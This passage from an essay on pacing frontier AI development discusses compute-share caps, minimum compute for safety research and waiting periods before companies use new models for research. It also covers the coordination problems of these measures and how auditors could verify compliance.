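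Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by setting two minimums, for example 70% of compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project in the 25% was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all of the project's code and results. A company would rarely want to use the 25% to develop a valuable new training method, since its rivals could use the method too.

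Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research might achieve much of the benefit without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take extra safety compute either from its customers or from capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers early on reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

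If that is right, a safety minimum would be easier to agree on, because no company would have to worry about a rival's research overtaking its own. But the result depends on how much safety research reduces the danger. If more research does little to improve safety, slowing capabilities matters much more.

If the audits worked, rivals could observe compute shares more easily than loss or capability, because each company would see a new figure for the others every two weeks. Percentages are also familiar, but 15%, 20% and 25% have all been cited, and they refer to different things. Nor would the same percentage cap require an equal sacrifice from every company. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could still use 150,000 for capabilities research, while a rival with 200,000 could use only 30,000. The smaller company would have to accept staying behind, and it might have too few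 customers to use the chips it took away from research.

Zero is the only research share that differs in kind from the others. Lifland and colleagues include it as a temporary option, in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. An auditor would still have to look for hidden research, but nobody could argue about whether a large training run fitted within the allowance. This limit resembles Schelling's "no gas", but companies would have to give up more than under any other share.

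### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) includes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time.

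While a company waits to use a new model, it keeps doing research with its previous one. Suppose research with the old model goes at 80% of the speed it would reach with the new one. During a 60-day wait, the company does 48 days' worth of work and loses 12. If the new model is so much better that research with the old one goes at only 30% of the speed, the company loses 42 days. A wait therefore slows research most after a big jump in ability, which is when people most need time to study the new model.

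In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new AI model. Both are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

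Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China.

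A company gives up little by waiting 14 days, which is an advantage if the aim is to get rivals to start waiting too. In the game between two laboratories, a company that holds back alone can lose everything it hoped to gain, but one that waits alone for 14 days loses less than 14 days of progress each time and can stop if nobody follows. This is close to Schelling's advice to break a large exchange into small ones. If OpenAI matched the 14 days, both companies could move to 30 and then to 60, using familiar calendar periods as stopping places.

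So far, however, companies have no single number to match. Amodei recommends a range, Anthropic has chosen a shorter period, and Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A range is a particularly poor focal point because one company could choose 60 days and another 90, and both could say they were following the proposal.

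A period of time is easier to match than a level of ability, because sixty days is the same length at every company, whatever its tokens, benchmarks or number of chips. But it is not much easier to observe. Somebody has to decide whether the new model advances the frontier and whether a project is research on capabilities, which brings back the problems of testing capability and classifying research. The starting date is also uncertain, because developers can keep training a model in stages for months. The public can see the release date, but by then the company may already have used the model internally for weeks.

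An outsider with the right records could check most of this. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which model each internal job used, when the job ran and which AI research jobs it launched. An auditor could search them for any use of the new model before the wait ended. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so a rival considering the same 14-day wait could ask those evaluators whether Anthropic was observing it.
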